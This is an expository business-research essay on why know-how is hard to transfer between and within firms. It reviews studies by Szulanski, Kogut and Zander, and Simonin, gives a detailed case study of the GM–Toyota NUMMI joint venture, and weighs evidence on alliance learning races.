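Transfers of know-how often fail even when the teacher is willing and the student is able, because some obstacles lie in the knowledge itself. The skill may be tacit, it may depend on many other things working at the same time, or nobody may know exactly why it works. In the simple model of learning strategies, which leaves out these obstacles, a fully receptive firm learns everything a fully transparent partner can show it.

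### Tacitness, complexity and ambiguity

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Many skills used at work are like this, so firms often have to move people as well as documents. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003, first published in 1993) gives the example of aircraft technology that went to Japan. Blueprints can carry much of the information a factory needs, but engineers and workers also had to move between the old site and the new one.

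Complexity is a separate problem. Kogut and Zander define it as the number of critical elements that interact in an activity, and some of those elements may lie outside the firm. They note that Italian companies invest abroad much less than companies from similarly rich countries, and guess that this is because the Italian companies' know-how depends on close ties within a region. For example, a machine maker may have a neighbour who already knows what it wants and can supply an odd part overnight, but it would not have that neighbour if it set up in Brazil. The Toyota production system is a well-known example of a method that depends on its surroundings.

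Suppose a practice works only if the copier gets every element right. When setting up a second site, the firm that owns the practice gets each element right 98 per cent of the time. A partner working alongside it gets each one right 96 per cent of the time, and an outsider 90 per cent. If errors are independent, the chance that the practice works is the chance of getting one element right, raised to the power of the number of elements.

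| Number of elements | Owner | Partner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 44% | 12% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |

Everyone can copy a practice with one element, but even the owner nearly always fails to copy one with 200. The owner's advantage over the outsider is largest between these extremes, where the partner also does far better than the outsider. *Replication*, by Bengtsson and Lindkvist, summarises a 2001 computer simulation by Rivkin that produced the same pattern for whole business strategies. At moderate complexity, the owner did best because it could still consult the original. A partner with staff inside the owner's plant can consult the original too.

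The third obstacle is knowledge ambiguity, or uncertainty about which actions or conditions produce a result. The biotech firm in the antibody example might credit its screening software for finding strong candidates unusually often, when the real reason is that one technician throws away any cell culture that grows slowly. If nobody has ever thought to mention that habit, the firm could hand over the software, answer every question honestly and still fail to pass on the skill.

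*The problem with knowledge ambiguity* (2014) separates uncertainty about what a practice consists of from uncertainty about how its parts cause the result, and argues that the two need different remedies. In the example, a visitor who watched long enough might notice the technician's habit, but somebody would have to run the process without it to find out whether it matters.

A firm can also get around ambiguity by copying everything, including the parts that look pointless. Bengtsson and Lindkvist report that Winter and Szulanski, who studied companies that open many similar outlets, suggest modelling each new outlet on an established one that works, since nobody can fully specify what makes it succeed. This is much harder for an alliance partner that sees only what it is shown on a tour.

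### Transfers inside a single company

Know-how is often hard to move even between two units of the same company, so it can't be hard to obtain only because its owners guard it. General Motors, for example, had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its own divisions. Managers tend to blame such failures on jealousy, poor incentives or a dislike of anything "not invented here".

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) tested that explanation on eight companies, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The companies identified 38 practices that required many people to work together, such as procedures for developing software, and 122 attempts by one unit to adopt a practice from another. For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party, and got back 271. The questions covered nine possible barriers and how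 hard the transfer had been, judged by delays, overspending, disappointed expectations and problems at each stage from the first decision to routine use.

Szulanski analysed the answers with canonical correlation. This method gives each barrier and each measure of difficulty a weight, and chooses the weights so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. The weights on the barriers were:

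| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causes of the practice's success are ambiguous | 0.34 |
| Source and recipient have a laborious, distant relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organisation gives transfers little support | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
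| Recipient is poor at retaining new practices | −0.25 |

The three largest weights belong to what Szulanski calls knowledge barriers, and the weights for the two measures of motivation are much smaller. Szulanski concluded that units fail to adopt good practices more because they don't know how to than because they don't want to. To explain the surprising negative weight in the last row, Szulanski notes that the companies reported each transfer within eight months of the recipient's first use of the practice, and suggests that units good at retaining practices were still holding on to their old ones.

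This is good evidence that goodwill is not enough, but it probably understates the importance of motivation. Szulanski accepted only companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to do so. If nearly everyone in a sample is willing, differences in willingness cannot explain much. Units that refused to cooperate may never have started a transfer, and Szulanski acknowledges that aborted transfers were hard to find. Szulanski also classifies a bad relationship as a knowledge barrier, which is debatable because people who get on badly may not try very hard.

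The exact weights are less certain than the order of the top three barriers. Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski left out the measure that most people had skipped, he could use 142, and the same three barriers came first, but the smaller weights changed.

### Transfers between companies

Two units of one company share an employer who can tell them to cooperate, and they face fewer legal obstacles to sharing documents. All three of Szulanski's main barriers are likely to be higher between firms, because the staffs have less background in common, they spend less time together, and each side has reasons to be careful about what it explains.

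Kogut and Zander argue that firms exist largely because they pass on know-how better internally than to outsiders. They cite David Teece's 1977 study of 27 projects, in which transferring the technology made up 2 to 59 per cent of the total project cost. Transfer costs were lower when a firm had transferred the same technology before and when the recipient was experienced.

For their own test, Kogut and Zander sent questionnaires to engineers who knew the history of major Swedish innovations. The answers covered 35 innovations and 82 transfers of the ability to manufacture them abroad. Half of the transfers went to wholly owned subsidiaries, and the rest went to licensees (26), joint ventures (12) and partners under other contracts (3). Companies were more likely to use their own subsidiaries when the know-how was complex, hard to write down or hard to teach to new workers. Know-how that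 was one standard deviation harder to write down had about twice the estimated odds of going to a subsidiary.

The results show where companies sent their know-how but not how well the recipients learned it, and Kogut and Zander could not collect detailed data on the recipients. A company might also keep to itself the skills that are hard to write down because they are its most valuable ones. The results became weaker when Kogut and Zander counted joint ventures together with subsidiaries, even though joint ventures are supposed to let partners share tacit skill. They suspect that a boundary between the partners' knowledge remains even inside a joint venture, but 12 cases are too few to establish that.

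### Surveys of alliance partners

Bernard Simonin studied ambiguity in alliances directly. For *Ambiguity and the process of knowledge transfer in strategic alliances* (1999), Simonin surveyed 147 multinationals about technology they had tried to learn from a partner. The study considers seven possible sources of ambiguity:

- how tacit the knowledge is;
- how far it depends on specialised assets;
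- how complex it is;
- how much experience the learner already has;
- how protective the partner is;
- how much the partners' national cultures differ;
- how much the two organisations differ.

In Simonin's model, these features affect learning through ambiguity. A tacit skill, for example, is hard to acquire because the learner cannot tell what produces the result. A firm that can't make its partner's skill less tacit may still be able to reduce the ambiguity, for instance by running joint experiments. Wijanto's *Peranan Ambiguity dalam Proses Alih Pengetahuan Melalui Aliansi Stratejik* applied the model to 95 respondents in Indonesia, and its results agreed with Simonin's.

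Simonin (2004), in *An empirical investigation of the process of knowledge transfer*, reduced the sources of ambiguity to tacitness and protectiveness and added two features of the learner, learning intent and learning capacity. Simonin divided learning capacity into resources, incentives and a cognitive part. The drug company would need all three: chemists it can spare to visit the biotech firm, rewards for what they bring back, and people who can make sense of it. Simonin estimated the links together using a structural equation model, a set of regressions that allows one factor to affect learning both directly and through another.

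Firms learned more when they intended to learn and less when they faced more ambiguity. These two effects were consistent and were also the most significant influences on learning. The effects of learning capacity and of the partner's protectiveness were less stable, varying with the firm's size, its own culture towards learning, the legal form of the alliance and whether the partners were competitors.

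So there is no general answer to how much a protective partner can prevent, and there are plausible reasons why. A large firm can send enough people to piece together what each was not told, and a joint venture puts the partners' staff in the same building even if head office would prefer otherwise. A competitor may know exactly which details to hide, but its partner is also more likely to guess them. Chance may also explain some of the variation, because splitting 147 firms into two groups leaves only about 70 in each, which is few for a model with so many links.

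The strong effect of intent seems to contradict Szulanski, who found that the recipient's motivation mattered little. Both results may be right, because Szulanski's companies had all decided that they wanted the transfers, whereas alliance partners differ greatly in what they want, and some are happy never to learn the partner's skill. But Simonin surveyed firms at one point in time, so hindsight may have affected their answers about intent, as it may have in Hamel's interviews. This is less of a problem in Szulanski's survey, which also covered the source and an observer.

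Simonin's two studies both rest on 147 multinationals, apparently the same ones, so they don't independently confirm each other either. *Knowledge Acquisition in International Strategic Alliances* (2019) reports that the effect of ambiguity on learning from a foreign partner depends on the learning firm's absorptive capacity. To reduce ambiguity, it recommends building strong relationships and choosing partners from countries with similar institutions. The first recommendation fits Szulanski's result on relationships, but it also implies that the friendliest alliances may leak the most know-how.

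### The cost of writing things down

A firm that wants to use a skill in ten factories has good reason to write it down. But in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) point out that whatever a firm does to make its technology easier to reproduce in its own plants may also make it easier for others to imitate. Firms accept this risk because they hope to spread their know-how faster than rivals can copy it.

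Kogut and Zander argue in the same article that much of a firm's know-how lies in how its people work together. If it rested only with individuals, a firm could change what it can do just by changing its staff. Hiring away a few of the partner's scientists may therefore not bring much. A scientist who leaves the biotech firm knows how to do one job there, and may have relied every day on colleagues who did the others.

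Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, tested whether making manufacturing know-how easier to write down and teach speeds both its transfer within a company and its imitation by competitors. Companies did transfer such know-how faster. But the time competitors took to imitate the product depended instead on how common the manufacturing knowledge already was among them and how continuously the innovator improved the product or process. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that writing know-how down speeds transfer than that it speeds imitation.

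One likely explanation is that competitors can buy the product and take it apart, but rarely see the manual for making it. An alliance partner may receive the manual as part of the agreement, or find it in a shared folder. The dilemma could therefore be more serious in an alliance than in the open market, though Zander and Kogut did not test this.

### What this means for a learning race

Some researchers describe knowledge as "sticky" and others as "leaky", and *Knowledge and Organization* observes that they generally discuss the two separately. In an alliance, the same skill can be both. A stranger who tours the biotech firm's laboratory for an afternoon will learn almost nothing about how its technicians judge a culture, but a chemist who works beside them for a year may learn most of it. Tacitness protects a firm's know-how from outsiders, but a joint laboratory is designed to overcome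 that barrier.

Written results transfer faster than know-how. If the biotech firm shares a two-page note showing that a particular change to an antibody makes it last twice as long in the blood, any experienced protein chemist can use it the same week, in this project or another. With written knowledge, the race depends mostly on the background each firm had before the alliance began, and the slower partner may have almost no time to respond.

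Tacit skill takes longer to pass on than a document, so the teaching firm can still stop the transfer partway if its partner stops cooperating. If the drug company's chemists need two years at the bench and their company stops answering the biotech firm's questions after one, the biotech firm can send the chemists home. They would leave with part of the method, which may be worth much less than half as much as the whole if every element has to be right.

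Ambiguity also complicates the race because a firm may not know when it has finished learning. The drug company might leave after two years, convinced that it has the whole method, and discover that something is missing only when its own antibodies fail. By then it has also given up its share of the joint work. A careful firm would try to design an antibody by itself before leaving, while it can still ask its partner questions, so the alliance may last longer than its managers planned.

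## What did General Motors and Toyota learn from each other at NUMMI?

New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI) was a joint venture in which General Motors (GM) and Toyota built cars at Fremont, California, from 1984 to 2010. Both companies learned from it, although people often cite it as a case of one-sided learning in which GM gained little. GM took far longer to learn Toyota's methods than Toyota took to learn how to manufacture in the United States, even though Toyota hid very little.

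### The plant and the agreement

GM opened the Fremont plant in 1962 and closed it in 1982, when it was one of the company's worst for productivity, quality and labour relations. *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* describes wildcat strikes, slowdowns, and alcohol and drugs on the premises, and puts the backlog of grievances (formal complaints by workers) at more than 6,000. Helper and Henderson (2014) put it at just over 1,000.

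GM wanted to use an idle plant, see closely how Toyota worked, and build a good small car, which it had failed to develop itself. Toyota needed to build cars in America because Japan had been limiting its car exports since 1981 to calm a trade dispute. Toyota hired John Shook in 1983, and he later taught its methods to GM managers. In an article for the Lean Enterprise Institute, he recalls that Toyota was confident about the mechanical side of production but worried about American workers and suppliers. Toyota had talked to Ford first, and Shook thinks Ford would have suited it just as well. GM had less choice of partner. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Toyota was a far better source of the knowledge GM wanted than any other possible Japanese partner.

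According to a Toyota company history, *Local Production Starts in North America*, Toyota's production divisions were uneasy about revealing their expertise in a shared plant, and its sales divisions worried about supplying a leading model to a competitor.

The two companies signed a memorandum in February 1983. Toyota (1984) announced that each would own half of the venture and appoint four of its eight directors, that Toyota would choose the president, and that the project would end within 12 years of the first car. Toyota would run the plant, and GM would sell the cars.

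### The regulator's conditions

The venture joined two large competitors, so the FTC had to decide whether it broke antitrust law. The commissioners provisionally accepted the venture by three votes to two in December 1983 and gave final approval in April 1984. The consent order capped production for GM at about 200,000 cars a year and limited the venture's life to 12 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC puts new conditions on GM-Toyota venture* reported that the order also restrained the companies from sharing data that would harm competition. The same newspaper's *FTC's approval keeps GM-Toyota joint venture on schedule* reported that they could exchange information on joint production.

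These conditions did little to slow learning about manufacturing. The two dissenting commissioners worried mainly about prices. Pertschuk (1983) complained in *Dissenting statement of commissioner Pertschuk* that the settlement only held the companies to the terms of their own illegal agreement. The time limit could have mattered more, since it gave both partners a deadline for learning, but the FTC lifted it in 1993.

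A footnote in the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of General Motors Corporation and Toyota Motor Corporation* (1983) records that GM called learning the venture's primary goal and that the agency's staff doubted its value. GM had good reason to emphasise learning to a regulator, who might see it as a public benefit, so the statement is weak evidence of how much GM's managers wanted to learn.

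### The same workers, twice the output

Production began in December 1984 with 1,200 workers. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that 99 per cent of the production workers and 75 per cent of the skilled trades workers were former GM-Fremont employees. They belonged to the same union as before, the United Auto Workers (UAW), under many of the same leaders. Apart from a new stamping plant, the factory had changed little, and it had only a few robots.

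Within two years, NUMMI's labour productivity was almost twice what GM had achieved at Fremont in its best years and 40 per cent above that of a typical GM assembly plant. Absence fell from over 20 per cent to under 3 per cent. The union filed about 50 formal grievances a year, roughly as many as it had filed every two weeks under GM.

In 1986, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured the gap between the two companies by comparing Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan with GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Helper and Henderson reproduce the MIT figures, in which the hours cover a standard set of assembly tasks.

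| | GM Framingham | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours |

By 1987, according to the UCLA team, NUMMI matched Toyota's quality and nearly matched its productivity.

Part of the improvement may have come from who applied and how much they needed the work. NUMMI rehired almost all the laid-off GM workers who applied, but those most hostile to the new arrangement may not have applied. Those who did had been out of their old jobs for two years, and the ones who had found new jobs were earning about 40 per cent less on average. NUMMI also began with a single small car, whereas GM had built several kinds of vehicle at Fremont, including trucks, so their hours per car are not perfectly comparable. But gratitude for a job seems unlikely to explain results that lasted. In 1993, almost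 ten years after the plant opened, its two car models ranked as the best compact cars built in the United States.

### Why the parts of the system need each other

Under the Toyota production system, a plant keeps very few parts in stock, and workers try to correct each fault where it occurs. Each section of the plant makes parts only when the next section requests more with a sign called a kanban. This saves space and money, but trouble in one section soon stops the others, so workers need to report faults quickly. At each station they can pull an andon cord to call the team leader, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem within 60 seconds.

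A team leader can respond quickly to a problem only if the team is small and its members know each other's jobs. NUMMI had teams of four to six workers, who learned to do one another's tasks. They also worked out the exact sequence of movements for each task themselves. This gave them a standard for noticing problems and a starting point for improvements, or kaizen. Error-proofing devices made it almost impossible to do some tasks wrong.

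The cord is of little use without the team. Helper and Henderson cite an estimate that stopping the line for a popular model can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Suppose workers pull the cord 100 times in a shift. If teams solve 95 of the problems before the line stops, and the other five each stop it for two minutes, the stops cost $100,000. If there are no teams and every pull stops the line for two minutes, the stops cost $2 million, and the plant manager will soon tell workers not to pull the cord.

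The system also depends on trust, because no contract can list every situation in which a worker should stop the line. Helper and Henderson call understandings based on such judgements relational contracts. Nobody can fully specify the judgements in advance or prove them afterwards, so each side keeps to the understanding mainly because it wants the relationship to continue. One worker from the old plant remembered the advice not to show a neighbour how to do your job, because management would then give both jobs to one of you. In a plant like that, a worker who suggests a faster method may help put a colleague out of work.

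NUMMI's contract required the company to cut managers' pay and take back work from outside contractors before laying anyone off. Many workers doubted that it would keep this commitment until 1987 and 1988, when weak sales left the plant running below 65 per cent of capacity. Instead of laying people off, NUMMI sent them to training classes and had them help plan production of the next model.

### What Toyota learned

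Toyota's managers did not know how much of their system would work in America. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues about "heavy arguments" over the andon cord, because some managers suspected that American workers would pull it just to get a rest. Toyota decided to copy the production system as closely as it could but adapt how it treated employees. Its promise of job security was largely unwritten in Japan, but at NUMMI it became part of the union contract. Wages followed those of the American car makers, and supervisors' evaluations did not affect pay.

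Toyota quickly learned to work with American employees. By Shook's account, the plant went from GM's worst to its best in a year. Learning to work with American suppliers took longer. Toyota wanted them to commit for many years while still competing with each other for its orders, which Higashi called the biggest hurdle. They reacted very badly at first and took about two years to begin performing well. North American parts made up around 55 per cent of the content of NUMMI's vehicles in 1986 and 75 per cent a decade later.

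Toyota also sent fewer people to help with major model changes, from about 300 in 1984 to 150 in 1988, 50 in 1992 and 20 in 1996. NUMMI needed less help as its staff became more capable, though Toyota also needed its experts at its growing number of other overseas plants.

By 1991, less than seven years after NUMMI built its first car, Toyota had plants of its own in Kentucky and Canada. Those plants also strengthened its bargaining position at NUMMI's Fremont plant, where the union accepted lower starting pay that year in return for a new truck line that Toyota could have put elsewhere.

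It is less clear how much NUMMI contributed to those plants. Honda and Nissan had opened American plants without GM's help, so Toyota could probably have managed alone, though at greater expense and with more mistakes. Toyota also learned rather little of GM's own skill. GM mainly gave it access to a workforce, a union and a set of suppliers, much as a local partner does in the ventures that Inkpen and Beamish describe. Toyota learned how to work with them mostly by running the plant, so GM could hardly have protected this knowledge by being more secretive.

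Toyota also stayed after it had learned what it wanted, whereas a firm in a learning race would leave. Shook thinks Toyota learned the basic lessons very early and stayed mostly out of loyalty. A less generous explanation is that staying was profitable. The plant soon built Toyota's cars as well as GM's, and in 1989 Toyota announced that it would invest another $350 million there.

### GM's first ten years

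At first GM gained access to Toyota's skill without acquiring it. In 1985 NUMMI built 64,766 Chevrolet Novas, a version of Toyota's Corolla that GM could sell without knowing how to make it. But this access did not let GM match Toyota's prices. When NUMMI later built nearly identical cars for both companies, buyers paid over 20 per cent more for the Toyotas.

GM had the opportunity to acquire the skill. In a second article for the Lean Enterprise Institute, Shook recalls that ten GM middle managers visited Toyota City in February 1984, and that three others soon went to NUMMI to manage stamping, paint and quality control. Eventually thousands of GM employees visited the plant.

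Many GM managers outside NUMMI thought Toyota's advantage lay in its equipment. Helper and Henderson quote Jeffrey Liker, a professor and GM consultant, who described a vice president ordering a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager immediately knew this was crazy, Liker said, because photographs couldn't capture the workers' motivation or the relationship between the union and management.

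Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*, found the same mistake in GM's early strategy. GM put andon cords and error-proofing stations into plants that had no team structure to support them, and the attempt failed. The first advisers to return from NUMMI became isolated "itinerants". Their colleagues did not share their vocabulary and had not agreed that GM needed what they had learned.

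GM was also trying a different approach, spending more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, which was more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. Meanwhile, NUMMI was outperforming GM's more automated plants. When Shook left Toyota in 1994, he thought GM still could not build small cars at a profit or use Toyota's production system.

### How GM caught up

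By then GM had laid some of the groundwork. In the 1980s, managers back from NUMMI had recast its methods as "Synchronous Production" and begun training large numbers of colleagues. GM had also turned its small technical liaison office at NUMMI into a training operation, which organised short and longer stays. *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)* (O'Reilly, 1998) describes how one experienced GM manager, Jamie Hresko, spent several weeks working on the assembly line, which is a much better way to learn when to pull the cord than looking at pictures of it.

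These efforts had more effect once senior management supported them. Jack Smith, who had led GM's side in the original negotiations, became chief executive in 1992 and authorised a team to build a model factory that combined the lessons of NUMMI. The team chose Eisenach in Germany, partly to get away from headquarters in Detroit and from the UAW. GM then used the same principles in Brazil and China before bringing them back to the United States. It also had to convert existing plants. *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) includes a short case on one of them, the Orion assembly plant.

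Inkpen concludes that GM steadily improved its quality and productivity relative to its main rivals, and that knowledge from NUMMI was a key factor. He credits GM's learning to planned assignments, visits, the liaison office, committed leaders and a network for spreading what people learned. He thinks firms more often than not learn little from their alliance partners, so by that standard GM did better than most.

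Helper and Henderson are less impressed, writing that GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently. Its share of the American market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, when it went bankrupt, and Chevrolet's quality ratings began to approach Toyota's only in 2012. The two accounts are compatible, because GM could improve a great deal and still be too late. GM's decline does not show that it learned nothing, since its problems went well beyond assembly.

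Inkpen's claim about what caused the improvement is harder to establish. Detailed studies of Toyota's methods appeared in 1990 and 1991, and GM had helped with one of them. Ford and Chrysler also set up joint ventures with Japanese firms. GM would probably have learned some of these methods without NUMMI, though more slowly and with fewer people who had seen them work.

By the 2000s GM needed the plant less. GM offered NUMMI's training course in Michigan and eventually closed the training operation at Fremont. Shook heard, but could not verify, that the quality of NUMMI's cars had fallen below GM's average. After GM's bankruptcy neither company needed the plant's capacity, and it closed. Shook's *How to Change a Culture* gives the date as spring 2010.

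### Why GM took so long

Low transparency explains little of the delay. Shook insists that Toyota did not hide its best methods. He worked for Toyota and is not neutral, but GM managers could hardly have run whole departments of the plant if its methods had been secret. NUMMI did reveal less about product development, because Toyota had designed the car in Japan. Helper and Henderson report that in the late 1980s Japanese companies needed 1.7 million engineering hours to develop a car and American companies needed 3.2 million, but a visitor to the assembly line could not have seen the reason for the difference.

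Knowledge ambiguity explains many of the early mistakes. Even Toyota's managers were unsure which of their practices made the company successful. They still got the system working at Fremont within two years, because they copied nearly all of it and sent people who had run it before. GM soon had people with experience of the system too, but it scattered them among colleagues who still worked the old way.

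Some delay in spreading Toyota's practices through GM was unavoidable. NUMMI's Japanese managers needed almost a year to adapt their consensus style of decision-making for American managers. They introduced problem-solving circles only in 1991, and Toyota's method for turning company strategy into departmental goals only in 1993. Toyota took nine years to bring these practices to one plant that it ran itself, so GM could not have converted an entire company in three or four.

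Differences between the two organisations made it harder for GM to adopt Toyota's system. NUMMI's success with former GM workers shows that the system could work with American employees and their union. GM's way of managing them was more of an obstacle. On its assembly lines, each worker repeated one narrow task, engineers designed the work, and a separate department checked for faults at the end. A new plant could start with teams, but an old one had to undo these practices first, which helps explain why GM began at Eisenach.

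GM lacked intent, but it lacked receptivity, the capacity to take in and use what it saw, even more. It was interested enough in learning to send people to NUMMI from the start, but its senior managers did not make the rest of the company act on what those people found. Its long success had made it less receptive. Throughout the 1970s, its executives attributed Japanese competition to low wages and poor working conditions, and some dismissed evidence of Toyota's superior productivity as wrong or misleading.

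Saturn is the best evidence for this explanation. In 1983 GM invested more than $5 billion in Saturn, its own project to reinvent how it designed and built cars and dealt with its workers. Helper and Henderson consider the project successful in many respects, but it too had very little effect on the rest of GM. GM had trouble learning from Saturn even though the project had no foreign partner that could hide anything and its employees knew GM well.

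Smith's arrival as chief executive also fits this explanation. GM now had a leader who knew what the venture was for, and it brought experienced people together in plants where they had the authority to use what they knew. Toyota had already been open for years, and its production system had not become fundamentally easier to understand. The published studies and the growing number of NUMMI veterans must also have helped, so the improvement was not due to Smith alone. Still, GM might have saved several years if it had sent its first returning managers to one plant together and let them reorganise it.

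## How common are learning races, and what does the slower partner lose?

GM learned far more slowly than Toyota at NUMMI, but Toyota did not leave once it had learned what it wanted, so even this well-known case of unequal learning was hardly a race. Neither one venture nor Hamel's nine alliances can show how common races are. That requires large samples, and researchers cannot interview the engineers in hundreds of alliances, so they look for indirect signs of a race. If a firm has acquired its partner's skills, its patents should draw more on the partner's patents. A firm that finishes learning first may buy its partner out or leave, and investors who expect this may bid up its shares.

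### Do partners become more alike?

Mowery and colleagues examined patents in 792 alliances for signs that the partners had become more alike. After the alliances, some partners' patents drew closer together and others moved apart. The partners' combined citation rate rose in only 191 alliances, or 24 per cent. The patents show no sign of convergence in the other three quarters.

Patent citation rates are only a rough guide to how often firms acquire each other's skills, since patents miss tacit skill and citation rates can change by chance. A few extreme cases also affect the totals. Calculated from the averages that Mowery and his co-authors report, the rises in citation rates total about 393 percentage points and the falls about 217. One alliance, with a fall of 50 points, accounts for nearly a quarter of the total fall.

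Among the 191 alliances, firms in equity joint ventures learned more than firms in contract alliances. The rate at which they cited their partners rose by about 1.1 percentage points more, a large difference given that the average rise was 1.0. The difference was no longer clear among the 155 firms with available sales and R&D figures. Firms learned less under one-way contracts, such as licences, than under contracts in which both sides contributed technology.

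The results support the view that absorptive capacity depends on the pair of firms. For each extra percentage point of a firm's patent citations that went to its partner before the alliance, that share rose by a further 0.7 points afterwards. R&D spending relative to sales made no clear difference, and larger firms learned less. The result on size may come from how the share is calculated, since ten new citations to a partner raise it by 10 points if a firm's patents contain 100 citations, but by only 0.1 points if they contain 10,000.

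Judged by patents, Japanese firms learned no more from their American partners than other foreign firms did, and possibly less. This counts against the idea that they were unusually good at absorbing their partners' skills. If Hamel, Doz and Prahalad were right that American firms contributed technology and Japanese firms contributed manufacturing skill, this measure should even exaggerate how much the Japanese firms gained, because patents record technology better than manufacturing skill.

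The study provides less evidence about rivals, since only about 15 of its 191 alliances joined firms in the same industry. Partners in these alliances transferred less knowledge, perhaps because rivals guard what they know or have less to teach each other. The researchers also used their measure to find out which kinds of firm learned more, not to compare the two partners in each alliance, so their results cannot show how often one partner learned more than the other.

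### Were Japanese joint ventures Trojan horses?

In 1986 Robert Reich and Eric Mankin warned in the *Harvard Business Review* that joint ventures with Japan "give away our future". The Trojan horse hypothesis, as their fear became known, holds that Japanese firms used joint ventures to absorb their American partners' skills and then pushed the partners out. In *'Trojan horse' or 'Workhorse'?*, Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999) tested this by following Japanese joint ventures in the United States over time. They concluded that the Japanese partners had not behaved as the hypothesis predicts.

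Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002), in *Are Joint Ventures with Local Firms an Efficient Way to Enter...*, describe the reasoning and give the figures from a 1995 version of the test. A Japanese firm that had learned what it wanted could buy out its partner, close the venture and start its own subsidiary, or stay and overcharge the venture for supplies. Building a new subsidiary takes years. If the firm overcharged the venture, it would bear part of the venture's losses, and the American partner could block decisions or report it to the tax authorities. Buying the partner out therefore seemed the most likely strategy.

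The researchers identified 58 US–Japanese ventures that were manufacturing in the United States in 1980 and recorded what had become of them by 1989.

| Outcome by 1989 | Ventures |
|---|---|
| Japanese partner bought the whole venture | 13 |
| American partner bought the whole venture | 7 |
| Ownership unchanged | 21 |
| Liquidated | 4 |
| Not explained in the 2002 account | 13 |

They compared the 13 Japanese buyouts, which fit the hypothesis, with the 28 ventures that the American partner bought or whose ownership did not change. Adding the four liquidations to the Japanese buyouts gives 17 against 28 (the 2002 account gives 15, but its own figures add up to 17). Either way, most of the ventures with a known outcome do not fit the hypothesis.

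The 13 unexplained ventures matter, though, because if all of them had been Trojan horses, the count would be 30 against 28. The test is also demanding, because it requires most ventures to have been Trojan horses. An American manager in 1980 would have wanted to know about even a one-in-five risk, and Japanese partners did buy out 22 per cent of the ventures.

But a buyout does not prove that there was a race. Japanese firms were investing heavily in America in the 1980s and had many reasons to want full control of a plant. American partners also bought out seven ventures, and nobody suggests that all of those were races. If each side had been equally likely to buy out the other, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur about a quarter of the time. An American firm that sold its half was also paid for it, so it may not have lost anything.

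Ventures that stayed the same are just as hard to interpret. Hennart and colleagues concede that a Japanese firm could leave a venture unchanged while using what it learned there to build up its own subsidiaries. They think this is unlikely, because the American partner would eventually withdraw, but they could not rule it out.

If Japanese firms gained by exploiting American partners, those that first entered the United States through a joint venture should have grown faster there than those that started alone. Among 65 Japanese firms that had begun manufacturing in the United States by 1985, the way they entered made no significant difference to how many employees, products or subsidiaries they had there in 1989. The amount of cash the parent company had generated mattered most.

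This is weak evidence that joint ventures brought no advantage. The firms that entered through a joint venture had about 23 per cent fewer employees than similar firms that entered alone, but the sample was so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 58 per cent fewer to 42 per cent more. Firms also chose how to enter, and those that knew least about America had the most reason to take a partner. If they grew as fast as the others, the partner may have helped them a great deal.

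Two later studies reached a similar conclusion for Europe. *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe* (Ishii and Hennart, 2009) took every two-partner Japanese–European venture that was manufacturing in Europe in 1987 and followed it until 1996. *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe* (Ishii and Hennart, 2010) extended the comparison to ventures in Japan. In both studies, the Japanese partners' behaviour fitted cooperative specialisation, in which each partner keeps to its own skill and the venture lasts, better than it fitted the Trojan horse hypothesis. That hypothesis failed even though counting dissolutions overstates support for it, since ventures can also dissolve for reasons unrelated to taking knowledge.

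### When rivals bring different skills

Most partners in these samples were not direct competitors. *Learning from competing partners* (Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell, 2000) studied only alliances between competitors, in Europe, North America and Asia. It divided them by what the partners contributed. In a scale alliance, both contribute similar capabilities, as when two drug companies share the cost of a factory that neither could fill alone. In a link alliance, they contribute different ones. NUMMI was closer to the second type, since Toyota brought its production system and GM brought a plant and access to American buyers.

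Partners were more likely to take over or reorganise link alliances, while scale alliances more often continued without much change. Both types were equally likely to shut down. Dussauge and his co-authors conclude that firms learn more in link alliances. This fits the less well-tested half of Lane and Lubatkin's idea, that a student firm learns more from a teacher firm whose specialised knowledge differs from its own.

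However, the researchers inferred learning from takeovers and reorganisations, which can have other causes. If one partner in a link alliance runs the factory and the other sells the product, a fall in sales may persuade the seller to give up its share even if neither has learned anything. Partners in a scale alliance do the same work and may have fewer reasons to rearrange it.

*Asymmetric performance* comes closer to measuring what the slower partner loses. It compares the partners' market shares in 135 alliances between competing car makers from 1966 to 1995. Link alliances changed the partners' relative shares more than scale alliances did, which the study attributes to unequal opportunities to learn.

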